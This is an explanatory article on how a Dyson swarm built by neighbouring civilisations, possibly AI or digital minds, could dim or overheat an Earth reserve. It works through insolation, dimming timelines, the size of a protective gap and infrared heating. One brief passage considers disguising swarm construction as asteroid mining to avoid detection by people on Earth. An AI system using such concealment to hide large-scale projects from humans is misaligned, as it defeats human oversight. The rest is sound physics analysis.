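# Physical threats to an Earth reserve from stellar engineering and astronomical time

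## An Earth reserve and the sunlight it depends on

An Earth reserve is an arrangement in which biological humans keep Earth and its ecosystems while a larger industrial civilisation uses the rest of the solar system. The members of that civilisation, the reserve's neighbours, might be humans, machines or digital minds (minds that run on computers instead of brains). The clearest proposal is Baum and Owe's *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2022), which would divide the territory between two sides of a moral dispute. One side would rearrange matter into whatever has the most value, even if that meant replacing humanity; the other would keep humans and the rest of Earth's life roughly as they are. Baum and Owe give Earth "plus some surrounding vicinity" to the second side and everything else to the first, and argue that neither gives up much, since the Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in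 the Milky Way. They leave open where the boundary would lie, but the reserve's safety depends on it. A reserve that covered the whole solar system would have no neighbours close enough to shade it, whereas one that covered only Earth and a little space around it would share the Sun with neighbours who could block its light. Baum describes the 2026 journal version as "a rough proposal" in *Publications*, his list of papers.

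An earlier version appears in *The Age of Robots* (1993) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He imagined biological humans living on Earth in comfortable retirement, paid for by taxes on automated companies. Anyone who wanted to grow beyond human limits would have to renounce legal standing as a human, including the right to live on Earth, and would receive enough money to set up a homestead in space. The companies would carry out their largest and most dangerous projects on the asteroids and small moons. Moravec saw that this activity could threaten Earth and suggested extending the rules that bind robot companies to cover planetary defence, but he did not work out what the defence would have to stop. Other versions differ mainly in how much they set aside. Baum and Owe trace the theme through Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom,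 who in 2014 discussed sparing the entire Milky Way. *Sanctuary for Humans*, a forum post, would set aside either Earth or the solar system.

Earth depends on sunlight that crosses 150 million km of space, and it sheds its heat into the same space. Others using that space could freeze Earth by blocking its light, without touching the planet, so even well-meaning neighbours would have to limit what they did there. Some people think Earth would be safe even without an agreement, because the solar system is so large that nobody would need this one planet, but this overlooks Earth's dependence on the space around it. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributes the claim to "e/accs", people who want AI development to go faster, and rejects it on the separate ground that neighbours who cared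 nothing for Earth would not give up even a sliver of income for it.

### Earth's energy balance

At Earth's distance from the Sun, according to NASA, each square metre facing the Sun at the top of the atmosphere receives about 1,360 watts. UNLV's *Earth's energy budget*, a teaching page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, gives 1,361.5. This is the insolation, S. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so its total output L is the insolation multiplied by the area of a sphere whose radius d is the distance from Earth to the Sun (one astronomical unit, or AU):

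L = 4πd² × S = 4π × (1.496 × 10¹¹ m)² × 1,361 W/m² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁶ W

Earth catches only the light that falls on its disc, which has an area of πR², where R is the planet's radius of 6,371 km. Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

πR² / (4πd²) = R² / (4d²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. In absolute terms this is 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W. MIRI uses the same fraction as the price of sparing Earth: neighbours who captured all the Sun's light, except for a hole pointing at Earth, would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of their income. As a measure of the light Earth now receives, the number is right. It is the full price only if letting that light through is all the neighbours have to do. Heat from their collectors and debris from their mines do not enter into it.

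Calculating Earth's temperature from sunlight starts with averaging the light over the whole globe. Earth intercepts sunlight as a disc of area πR² but has a surface area of 4πR², so the average is S/4, or 340 W/m². NASA estimates that clouds and other bright surfaces reflect 29% of this back to space, the atmosphere absorbs about 23%, and the ground and oceans absorb the remaining 48%. The reflected share is the albedo, A, usually rounded to 0.3.

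A planet at a steady temperature radiates as much power as it absorbs. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a perfect radiator at temperature T (in kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero) gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting the two equal gives

(1 − A) × S/4 = σT⁴

With A = 0.3, the left side is 238 W/m². Dividing by σ gives T⁴ = 4.2 × 10⁹, so Earth's effective temperature is 255 K, or −18 °C. UNLV gives the same figure, and about 5 °C for an Earth that reflected no sunlight, so albedo lowers the temperature by about 23 degrees.

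The actual average at the surface is about 288 K, or 15 °C. The greenhouse effect makes up the difference of 33 degrees, and a very simple model, which Wikipedia's *Earth's energy budget* describes, reproduces it. Treat the atmosphere as a single layer that lets sunlight in but absorbs a fraction ε of the infrared light rising from the ground. The layer radiates what it absorbs, half of it upward and half back down. Of the σTₛ⁴ that leaves a surface at temperature Tₛ, only the fraction 1 − ε/2 then gets out to space, so the balance becomes

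(1 − A) × S/4 = (1 − ε/2) × σTₛ⁴

Setting ε to 0.78 gives a surface at 288 K and a layer at 242 K, both close to observed averages. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because ε is a single number standing in for clouds, water vapour, carbon dioxide and everything else in the air that absorbs infrared. Still, the equation is good enough to show where a reserve is vulnerable. Its left side is the power absorbed per square metre, and any other source of power adds to it, including infrared light from a neighbour's machinery and heat from factories on the ground.

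### The effect of a one percent change

Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a small percentage change in absorbed sunlight changes the temperature by a quarter of that percentage:

ΔT/T ≈ ¼ × ΔS/S

A 1% change in sunlight would change Earth's effective temperature of 255 K by 0.64 K, and its surface temperature by 0.72 K, if the air, ice and clouds stayed as they were.

Feedbacks amplify changes in Earth's temperature. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting snow uncovers darker ground. Climate scientists include these feedbacks in the equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated this warming at 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, and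 the extra heating from a doubling at about 3.9 W/m². One percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs is 2.4 W/m², or about 0.6 of a doubling, so 1% more sunlight would warm Earth by roughly 1.8 °C, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.4 °C. That is about two and a half times the change without feedbacks. Feedbacks also amplify cooling, so losing 1% of its sunlight would cool Earth by a similar amount.

This conversion is rough. It assumes that a watt of sunlight warms the Earth as much as a watt trapped by carbon dioxide, which is nearly but not exactly true. It also gives the final temperature, which the oceans can take centuries to approach, so a shadow that passes in a day cools the Earth far less than a permanent one of the same depth. The conversion is less accurate for larger changes. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, compared climate models under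 a brightening Sun and found that simple energy-balance models generally warmed more than three-dimensional ones, which calculate winds, clouds and the movement of water. When sunlight dims, spreading ice reflects more of it and deepens the cooling. The figure of 1.8 °C per 1% is therefore a fair guide to changes of one or two percent, but not to changes of ten percent.

### Dyson swarms

Whether neighbours could affect sunlight on this scale depends on how much of it they collect. The standard picture of a civilisation that collects nearly all of its star's light comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1960 paper *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, which proposed a way to find extraterrestrials. Dyson reasoned that an industrial species would keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy, and he used our solar system to estimate what it could reach. At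 1% growth a year, he noted, industry expands a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread around the Sun at twice Earth's distance, would form a layer two to three metres thick, enough to live in. This "artificial biosphere" would hide its star and glow in the infrared, where a telescope might detect it. Dyson added that he was not arguing this would happen in our own system.

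Dyson meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, not the solid ball that many readers pictured and science fiction still depicts. Within the year, he replied to letters about his article that a solid shell or ring would be "mechanically impossible" (Wright 2020). Wright explains that a star exerts no net gravitational pull on a uniform shell around it, so nothing keeps the shell centred, and any small push would set it drifting until it hit the star. The shell would also buckle. Wright still uses "Dyson sphere" for any large collection of artificial material around a star, but "Dyson swarm" is the better name for what Dyson described.

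The supply of materials is a serious objection. Narasimha, Safonova and Sivaram (2023) point out in *Making Habitable Worlds* that Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium, and that only about 13% of its mass is usable for building. They estimate that breaking up all the inner planets would supply 42 kg for each square metre of a sphere at 1 AU, compared with about 2,000 kg in Dyson's sketch. Earth accounts for about half of that 42 kg. The shortage is a strong objection to a habitable layer metres thick, but a much weaker one to a swarm that only gathers energy, because uninhabited collectors can be thin.

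A swarm differs from a shell in ways that matter for a reserve. Neighbours can build a swarm one collector at a time, and its covering fraction, the share of the sphere around the Sun that it blocks, can be anything from almost nothing to almost everything, so there is no completion date that marks the start of the harm. A swarm can also have a gap, which is what makes it conceivable to spare Earth. The kind of harm depends on the collectors' distance from the Sun. At twice Earth's distance, where Dyson put them, they would block none of Earth's sunlight but would send infrared back towards Earth. Inside Earth's orbit, they could pass between Earth and the Sun.

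### Harms from neighbours and harms from time

Within decades to millennia, neighbours might dim Earth's sunlight, warm the planet with waste heat, or send mined bodies and debris across its path. Dyson's estimate of 3,000 years was based on slow growth; at 10% a year, the same trillionfold expansion takes about 290 years. These threats all depend on what the neighbours choose to build and where, so restraint or better design could prevent them.

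The other danger is the Sun itself, which brightens as it ages. Haqq-Misra and Wolf take sunlight to be about 10% stronger a billion years from now, an average of 1% per hundred million years, and estimate that plants could last for up to about 1.8 billion years. Silicate weathering, in which rain and rock react to remove carbon dioxide from the air, could slow the warming. If the reaction speeds up in a warmer climate, it weakens the greenhouse effect and offsets part of the warming. This takes around half a million years, which may be fast enough to respond to the Sun's brightening for a long time but is too slow to help against a swarm that changed Earth's sunlight by 1% in a century.

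The two dangers also call for opposite kinds of protection. If the neighbours leave Earth and its light alone, the first danger goes away, but the second still arrives at its expected time. Stopping the second would take a deliberate intervention, such as shading the planet, moving it or altering the Sun, and a treaty that forbade all interference with Earth or its sunlight would rule that out too.

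## How collectors around the Sun would dim Earth, and what gap would prevent it

A reserve's warning time depends on how fast its neighbours could build collectors. Most later estimates start from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which examines whether one civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. The launches would take about six hours of the Sun's output, so the paper proposes dismantling Mercury to build collectors that could supply it.

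### Dismantling Mercury

Mercury lies close to the Sun, where light is strong, and consists of about 70% metal and 30% silicate rock. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.21 × 10²² m². Spreading half of the planet's mass over that sphere would give 3.92 kg per square metre, the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg call this ample, since a mirror needs only a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick and struts to support it.

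The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface, which power a mine and an electromagnetic launcher. Factories turn the launched material into orbiting collectors, which beam power back to Mercury so that more material can be mined and launched. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the light falling on a collector reaches Mercury as usable power. A tenth of that power goes into launching, at about nine megajoules per kilogram, and the rest goes into processing or is lost. They also assume that half of the material is usable and that each load takes five years to become a working collector.

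On these assumptions, energy hardly limits the swarm's growth. A square metre of collector at Mercury's distance receives about 9,000 watts, of which 3,000 reach the mine and 300 go into launching. That lifts about a tonne a year, enough for some 130 more square metres of collector. A collector therefore supplies as much energy as its own launch required in under three days, but the new collectors it makes possible take five years to start working. This delay is the main limit on growth. If it fell to one year, the swarm could be completed in roughly a decade on the same energy assumptions.

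With the five-year wait for processing, Mercury is fully mined after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass is removed in the last four years. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post on space governance, rebuilt the model and put the share mined in those four years at 99%. At that rate, the total mass mined grows a hundredfold in four years, doubling about every seven months. The last load still needs five years of processing, so the swarm is complete around year 36.

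Earth's sunlight would follow the same curve. If collectors inside Earth's orbit are spread evenly, the share of sunlight that Earth loses equals their covering fraction. Counting back from completion at a steady doubling time, the swarm would cover half the sphere seven months before the end, 10% two years before and 1% four years before. Six years before the end it would cover 0.1%, and the loss would be about as large as the ordinary variation in the Sun's output over its 11-year cycle. For thirty years, then, a thermometer on Earth would show almost nothing, and the remaining six would take the planet from a barely measurable loss to darkness or near it. (Collectors in random positions would partly shade one another. With a total area equal to the sphere's, they would block about 63% of the light, which is no comfort.)

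People on Earth might notice the construction before any dimming. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers whether a builder could disguise the work as asteroid mining, since thin collectors seen edge-on are nearly invisible to telescopes. It puts the chance of this working at only about 20%, and even then not for long.

### Disputes over the schedule

Mercury would probably melt before the schedule ended. In the last years, the collectors would send much of the Sun's output to the small planet, which would have to radiate away any energy not used to lift rock. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that a Mercury absorbing all of the Sun's power would settle at 97,000 K. Iron and silicates melt at around 2,000 K, and even tantalum hafnium carbide, the most heat-resistant material the post considers, melts at about 4,000 K. The post concludes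 that the mine would reach its heat limit after about two decades, and dismantling the planet would then take decades to millennia longer.

The range is wide because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature. If the mine gives off as much heat as the energy it spends on lifting, as the post assumes, removing the whole planet takes about 14,000 years at a surface temperature of 1,000 K, 850 years at 2,000 K and 50 years at 4,000 K. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure, in which only a tenth of the energy goes into launching, could make each of these times up to nine times longer.

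The objection matters less for Earth, because darkening it would take only a small fraction of Mercury's mass. An iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick over the entire sphere would weigh about 3 × 10²⁰ kg without struts, or a thousandth of Mercury's mass. A mine held at 2,000 K could lift that much in one to thirteen years, depending on which of the two efficiencies is right. The iron could also come from the asteroid belt, where it would use about 14% of the belt's mass, and the scattered bodies there shed heat far more easily than one planet does. Heat therefore probably rules out dismantling Mercury in 31 years, but it does not rule out a swarm that blocks the Sun on a similar schedule.

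The other disputes concern the rate of growth. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* criticizes the 2013 model for not accounting for refining and building infrastructure, but also argues that five years is far too long for each collector once machines can do all the work. It expects builders to use asteroids and estimates that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years. The author calls this a subjective opinion and has not published the model behind it. One reader replied that industry able to double every month could consume Mercury in about four years if heat were no obstacle.

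Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, stayed closer to present technology and reached a much more modest result. He proposed 5.5 billion satellites orbiting Mars, which he chose over Mercury because spacecraft reach it more easily and electronics survive there. After fifty years the satellites would supply 18.35 terawatts, humanity's power consumption in 2019 and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. Because they would circle Mars, they would never come between Earth and the Sun. The abstract of the journal version, *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson Sphere* (2022), gives the swarm's efficiency as 0.74–2.77% of solar output. This cannot be the share of the Sun's light the swarm captures, because that much light would carry more than a hundred billion times the power the swarm supplies.

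Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, accepts that builders could finish a swarm in decades but doubts that they could maintain a large one for long, because of collisions and asteroid impacts. The swarm's eventual failure would do little to protect Earth, which could freeze long before then.

None of this shows when anyone could build a swarm. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticizes people who expect Dyson swarms soon after advanced AI for rarely working out how hard the swarms would be to build. It treats the 2013 paper as a striking example of exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics permits before anyone can build it. Such work can correctly identify what is possible decades in advance, as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did for rockets in 1903, but it gives little guidance on dates. The 31 years are therefore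 best read as an estimate of what is physically possible, not as a forecast. The claim that the dimming would come late and suddenly is better supported, because any industry that builds itself from its own output does most of its building at the end.

### The size of the gap

Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, concluded that life on Earth could survive only if the sphere extended beyond Earth's orbit. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, smaller spheres either ran too hot to work efficiently or blocked too much of Earth's sunlight. Leaving a gap would prevent the loss of light.

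To preserve normal daylight, the hole would have to take up a larger share of the sphere than MIRI's figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That figure would be enough only if the Sun were a point, but the Sun is a disc 109 times as wide as Earth, and every part of it contributes to daylight. Through a hole of that size at Mercury's distance, someone on Earth would see only about one part in 29,000 of the Sun's face, and noon would be roughly as bright as fourteen full moons.

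The following calculation of the true size is original and comes from no published source. Picture every straight line that runs from some point on the Sun's face to some point on Earth. Together the lines fill a cone that tapers from the Sun's radius R☉ (696,000 km) at one end to Earth's radius R⊕ (6,371 km) at the other. A collector inside the cone takes light from at least part of Earth, and a collector outside it takes none. At distance r from the Sun, with Earth at distance d, the cone has radius

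ρ = R☉(1 − r/d) + R⊕(r/d)

At 0.39 AU this gives 424,000 + 2,500 km, or about 427,000 km. The Sun's width accounts for nearly all of it. A circular hole of that radius takes up

ρ² / (4r²) = (4.27 × 10⁵ km)² / (4 × (5.83 × 10⁷ km)²) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵

of the sphere, about 30,000 times the point-Sun figure.

The hole has to follow Earth around the Sun, unless the neighbours keep its whole yearly path clear. That path is a band 2ρ wide around the sphere. Its area is 2πr × 2ρ, which is ρ/r, or 0.73%, of the sphere. Treating the Sun as a point gives a band covering only 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, which is about 170 times too narrow.

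Both figures depend strongly on where the collectors are:

| Distance of collectors from the Sun | Radius of clear path | Moving hole, share of sphere | Fixed band, share of sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.047 AU (10 solar radii) | 664,000 km | 0.23% | 9.5% |
| 0.39 AU (Mercury) | 427,000 km | 0.0013% | 0.73% |
| 0.72 AU (Venus) | 199,000 km | 0.00009% | 0.19% |
| 0.99 AU (just inside Earth's orbit) | 13,000 km | 0.0000002% | 0.009% |

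The first row is a plausible case. Harry puts a swarm at 10 solar radii, where collectors need much less material for the same power. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* also predicts that rivals would build inside one another's swarms to reach the light first, so construction would move towards the Sun until heat stopped it. Each layer would need a hole in line with Earth, and the innermost hole would take up the largest share of its sphere.

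The neighbours would lose less sunlight to the hole than its size suggests. Of the light that passes through it at Mercury's distance, 99.997% misses Earth. At Earth's orbit, this light has spread over a patch about 2.2 million km in radius, and a second layer of collectors just beyond Earth could catch nearly all of it without shading the planet. The permanent loss would then fall to little more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so MIRI's number is roughly right for the share of sunlight lost, though it greatly understates the share the hole must let through. The outer layer would send infrared towards Earth, which is a separate problem. Keeping the Moon lit as well, for nocturnal animals, would widen the hole at 0.39 AU to about 575,000 km in radius but would barely change the band.

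### Keeping collectors out of the way

Collectors in ordinary orbits cannot leave an empty band, because any free orbit lies in a plane through the Sun's centre and so crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per circuit. A collector could stay out of the band only if the pressure of sunlight held it up. Near the edge of the band, this pressure would have to support just 0.7% of the collector's weight in the Sun's gravity, but over the Sun's poles it would have to support all of it. Even a perfect mirror could hover over the poles only if it weighed less than about 1.5 grams per square metre, and Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors are about 2,600 times too heavy for that.

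Heavier collectors could turn edge-on while they crossed the cone. One orbiting in Earth's plane at 0.39 AU would enter the cone about every 118 days and take up to six and a half hours to cross it, so it would lose about 0.2% of the energy it would otherwise collect. The average loss across an evenly spread swarm equals the fraction of the sphere that the hole occupies, 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. But this method depends on working machinery. If a twentieth of the collectors in a complete swarm jammed face-on, Earth would lose a twentieth of its sunlight.

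Collectors that cannot turn could avoid shading Earth by timing their orbits. At 0.397 AU an orbit takes a quarter of a year, so a collector there overtakes Earth three times a year, always at the same three points of Earth's orbit. It never shades Earth if it passes above or below the cone at all three points, and a tilt of about one degree is enough if the orbit is oriented correctly. The pull of the planets and the pressure of sunlight would slowly disrupt the timing, so the collectors would need to correct their course occasionally. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors have ample energy for this.

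If the neighbours clear the band only partly, Earth dims in proportion to what remains. Collectors that cover 1% of the band hide, on average, 1% of the Sun's face. The dimming therefore depends on how crowded the band is, rather than on the covering fraction of the whole swarm. Harry estimates that capturing 1% of the Sun's output would take 0.7% of Mercury's mass, which fits half-millimetre foil at Mercury's distance. Spread evenly, such a swarm would dim Earth by 1%. But material launched from Mercury starts out in Mercury's orbital plane, which is tilted seven degrees from Earth's. If the collectors' orbits kept that tilt but leaned in different directions, the collectors would crowd towards Earth's plane and dim Earth by about 5%. If they all passed over the Sun's poles instead, the loss would be about 0.6%. Steep orbits reduce the shadow, but they do not remove it without turning or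 timing.

### How much dimming Earth could stand

At roughly 1.8 °C of cooling for each 1% of sunlight lost, a permanent loss of 0.1% would cool Earth by about 0.2 °C, which would be hard to distinguish from natural variation. A 1% loss would more than reverse the warming of the industrial era. A 3% loss would cool Earth by about 5 °C. For comparison, the last ice age was 5 to 7 °C colder than the pre-industrial climate, according to the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

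If sunlight fell far enough, spreading ice would cool Earth so much that the ice would reach the equator without any further dimming. Models disagree about how much dimming this would take. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko put it at only 1.6%, using an energy-balance model that he could work through by hand. Models that calculate the circulation of the atmosphere and oceans give higher figures. Voigt and Marotzke (2010) cut the Sun's output in one such model of the present-day planet, and it froze over completely at a cut of between 6% and 9%. Yang, Peltier and Hu (2012) used a different model and needed 10 to 10.5%, but when they made the ice and snow slightly more reflective, 6% was enough.

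The later results deserve more weight, since winds and currents carry heat that does much to limit the spread of ice. Still, the threshold shifts by four percentage points with the brightness of ice, so approaching it would be unsafe. Avoiding global glaciation would require keeping the loss of sunlight well below 6%, and preserving the present climate would require holding it to a few tenths of a percent. In the 2013 schedule, the loss from an evenly spread swarm without a gap would rise from 1% to 10% in two years.

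Plants would suffer from cold before they ran short of light. In full sun, photosynthesis in a single leaf of wheat or rice levels off at between a quarter and a half of full sunlight. Leaves lower in the canopy are short of light, so photosynthesis across a whole field falls more nearly in proportion to sunlight, but losing 1 or 2% of sunlight would reduce it by no more than about 1 or 2%. In the sea, oceanographers usually place the bottom of the sunlit layer at the depth that 1% of surface light reaches. Because light fades exponentially with depth, halving the sunlight would make the light level now found there occur only 15% shallower, although growth in the water above would fall by more than 15%.

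Studies of nuclear war give an idea of how a large, sudden loss of sunlight would affect food production. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) modelled 150 million tonnes of soot from burning cities, which cut the average sunlight reaching the ground by up to 100 W/m², more than half. The surface cooled by 7 to 8 °C for several years and was still 4 °C colder after a decade. Xia and colleagues (2022) fed similar climates into crop models and found that world production of food calories fell by about 90% within three or four years. Comparable dimming by collectors would be worse, because soot falls out of the air within years and, while aloft, absorbs sunlight and keeps some of the heat in the atmosphere. A collector near Mercury's orbit would intercept the energy before it reached Earth, for as long as the collector lasted.

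The oceans would slow the cooling. In total darkness Earth would at first lose about 240 W/m², and the wind-mixed upper 50 metres of the sea would cool by about one degree every ten days. Much of the sea surface could freeze within a year or so, while continental interiors would freeze within weeks. With 10% less sunlight, the same layer would start to cool at a tenth of that rate. The deep ocean would lag by decades to centuries and stay liquid under ice for a very long time, warmed from below by Earth's interior.

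This delay leaves some room to correct a mistake. When Voigt and Marotzke restored full sunlight to their model shortly before the ice closed, the ice melted back rapidly, even though only a narrow strip of open water remained at the equator. Once ice covers the whole ocean, full sunlight is not enough to melt it, because the white planet reflects too much of the light. Geologists think that Earth escaped its past global glaciations only after volcanoes had added carbon dioxide to the air for millions of years. Neighbours who closed the gap by accident would therefore have to reopen it before the ice reached the equator.

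## Infrared heat from collectors inside and outside Earth's orbit

A gap in the swarm would let daylight reach Earth, but Earth's temperature would also depend on infrared light from the collectors. Collectors turn sunlight into work, and nearly all work ends as heat, which leaves as infrared. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect other civilisations, notes that a swarm would give off observable waste heat however it was built. MIRI estimates what a builder would give up by leaving a hole for sunlight "not transformed to infrared", but some of the transformed sunlight would reach Earth too.

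Neighbours could not avoid giving off heat for long by storing the energy they collect. Wright (2020) points out in *Dyson Spheres* that the Sun gives off enough energy in about 30 million years to pull itself apart completely. Smaller stores fill much sooner. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity would use less than an hour and a half of the Sun's output. Wright allows only mass as a lasting store. Neighbours might turn sunlight into antimatter, and with perfect conversion a million years of production would weigh nearly twice as much as the Moon. They could also send the energy out of the solar system as radio waves or laser light. A swarm that does neither soon gives off as much energy in heat as it takes in as light.

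### A swarm inside Earth's orbit

Suppose that a complete swarm at Mercury's distance captures all the Sun's light and uses it on the spot. The Sun's whole output still crosses Earth's orbit, 1,361 watts to the square metre, but now as infrared. Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight and very little thermal infrared. If it absorbs everything, its effective temperature follows from

S/4 = σT⁴

which gives 278 K, or 5 °C, against 255 K today. (A swarm that wide also shines a little on Earth's flanks, which adds about 3 K.) The common statement that a Dyson swarm would freeze Earth is therefore wrong about the planet's energy supply, which would go up. It is partly right about the ground.

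The greenhouse effect depends on air that lets sunlight in. When the incoming light is infrared too, the air blocks it on the way in as well as on the way out. In the one-layer model of the atmosphere, write F for the average infrared arriving from the swarm, Tₐ for the temperature of the layer and Tₛ for that of the ground. The layer and the ground then balance when

εF + εσTₛ⁴ = 2εσTₐ⁴

(1 − ε)F + εσTₐ⁴ = σTₛ⁴

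The solution is σTₛ⁴ = F for any value of ε. The greenhouse effect vanishes, and ground and air both settle at 278 K, which is 10 degrees colder than today's surface and colder than the last ice age. Weather would probably weaken too, since air rises and forms rain much less when it is no cooler than the ground.

Hotter collectors would warm the ground more. A black panel at 10 solar radii that radiated heat only outward would run at about 1,830 K, close to the melting point of iron, and emit most strongly at about 1.6 micrometres. Clear air lets much of that light through. If the ground absorbed all of the light reaching Earth, the greenhouse effect would work as it does now and the surface would average 315 K, or 42 °C. The average surface temperature would therefore be somewhere between 5 and 42 °C. Narrowing that range would require a climate model with winds, clouds and a detailed treatment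 of water vapour.

Climate modellers have studied a milder natural version of this problem on planets orbiting red dwarf stars, which shine mostly in the near-infrared. Ice reflects less of that light than of sunlight, so these planets can lose a larger share of their starlight than Earth could before they freeze over. The difference would be even larger under a cool swarm, because snow absorbs nearly all of the infrared such a swarm emits. The feedback that spreads ice across a dimming Earth would almost disappear.

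Earth does freeze if the energy goes elsewhere. When a share w of the Sun's output leaves the swarm as heat, evenly in all directions, and the rest never comes near Earth,

T = 278 K × w^¼

At w = 0.93, Earth's average temperature is at the freezing point of water. If neighbours sent a third of the captured light out of the solar system, which is all that Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors could turn into usable power, Earth would settle at about −22 °C. A formula in Wright's *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives a theoretical limit: an ideal sphere at Mercury's distance could export about 95% of the energy it collects, which would leave Earth at 133 K (−140 °C). Large lasers, antimatter factories, and radiators that aimed ordinary waste heat away from Earth would all have this cooling effect.

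The same accounting applies while a swarm is growing. An evenly spread swarm that covers 1% of the sphere removes 2.4 W/m² of the sunlight Earth absorbs and returns up to 3.4 W/m² as infrared. In the one-layer model, this changes the surface temperature by between −0.1 and +0.3 K before feedbacks. The cooling of 1.8 °C for each 1% of lost sunlight therefore applies only if the swarm does not radiate the captured energy towards Earth as heat. In Armstrong and Sandberg's construction plan, the swarm radiates most of that energy as heat because only about 3% of it goes into lifting rock, so it would dim Earth's sunlight long before it cooled the surface.

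### Why a gap overheats the planet

With a gap in the swarm, Earth would receive its normal sunlight and nearly as much power again as infrared from the rest of the swarm. This is consistent with conservation of energy because the swarm radiates its heat in all directions, while the gap adds only a narrow beam of sunlight in Earth's direction.

In the one-layer model, Earth's surface behind a complete swarm with a gap for full daylight would be at 64 °C if the air absorbs the swarm's infrared and 86 °C if the ground does. Feedbacks would raise both temperatures. For small swarms, a rough estimate that includes feedbacks is 1.6 to 2.6 °C of warming for each 1% of coverage. Holding the warming to 0.3 °C would be much harder for the neighbours than leaving the gap, because they would have to keep the heat reaching Earth below 0.1 or 0.2% of what a complete swarm would send.

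Closing the gap would stop the overheating but kill the plants. Photosynthesis in land plants uses light between about 400 and 700 nanometres, and a black swarm at Mercury's distance emits practically none of it. Collectors at 10 solar radii would glow a dull orange and supply about 1% of the light Earth now gets in that range, roughly what reaches the floor of a dense forest. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* cites an estimate by Haberl and colleagues of about 50 billion metric tons for the productivity of the world's wild plants. Almost all of that growth would stop, and crops would fail too. Arctic plants survive months of winter darkness partly because the cold slows how fast they burn their stored sugar, so plants on a dark Earth that stayed warm would starve sooner. Fungi and bacteria could live on the remains for a while, and some microbes around deep-sea vents need no light.

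Filtering the sunlight would be a compromise between the two. Inside a complete, cool swarm, Earth would keep its present average temperature if the gap admitted about 13% of normal sunlight. Plants can use only about 37% of the Sun's power, so a filter that passed only that part would let the neighbours raise the useful light to around a third of normal without adding heat. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) proposes artificial lighting or light pipes for people living on the dark outer side of a sphere, and a reserve might use either instead. But life on Earth would then last only as long as somebody maintained the equipment, and the arrangement would fit only loosely with the idea of leaving Earth as it is.

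### A swarm outside Earth's orbit

Collectors beyond Earth's orbit leave daylight alone and heat the planet from the other side. A complete sphere has to radiate the Sun's whole output from its outer surface. If that surface is black and the sphere's radius is R astronomical units, its temperature is

T ≈ 394 K / √R

*Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) also shows that a larger sphere is cooler but still emits as much total power as its star.

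The inside of the sphere is at the same temperature, so infrared fills the space within. Earth would receive it from every direction, on the night side as well as the day side. Each square metre of the planet's surface would take in σT⁴, or 1,361/R² watts, on top of the sunlight. With the one-layer model and no feedbacks, the results are as follows:

| Radius of complete sphere | Temperature of sphere | Infrared on each square metre of Earth | Earth's average surface temperature |
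|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AU (just outside Earth's orbit) | 394 K | 1,361 W | 146 °C |
| 1.5 AU (Mars) | 321 K | 605 W | 91 °C |
| 2.13 AU | 270 K | 300 W | 59 °C |
| 5.2 AU (Jupiter) | 173 K | 50 W | 24 °C |
| 10 AU (near Saturn) | 124 K | 14 W | 17 °C |
| 30 AU (Neptune) | 72 K | 1.5 W | 15 °C |

Today's average is 15 °C. Even at Jupiter's distance the warming is 9 degrees before feedbacks, which might more than double it.

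Panels at 2.13 AU that reflected just 5% of the sunlight striking them would also light Earth's night side about as brightly as a heavily overcast day. Animals and plants that depend on darkness would lose it, regardless of the temperature.

Peters modelled a sphere of this kind, made of solar panels, by balancing the radiation it absorbs against the radiation it emits. The Sun-facing side of each panel is a semiconductor, which acts as a grey body, meaning that it absorbs and emits less than a black surface would. Behind it, a black outer layer sheds heat into space and keeps the cells cool enough to work. At 1 AU, his complete sphere runs at around 400 K, in line with the simple formula, and converts at most 25% of the light. The best semiconductor for it has a band gap (the smallest photon energy it can use) of about 1.3 electronvolts. A larger sphere would be cooler but need more silicon.

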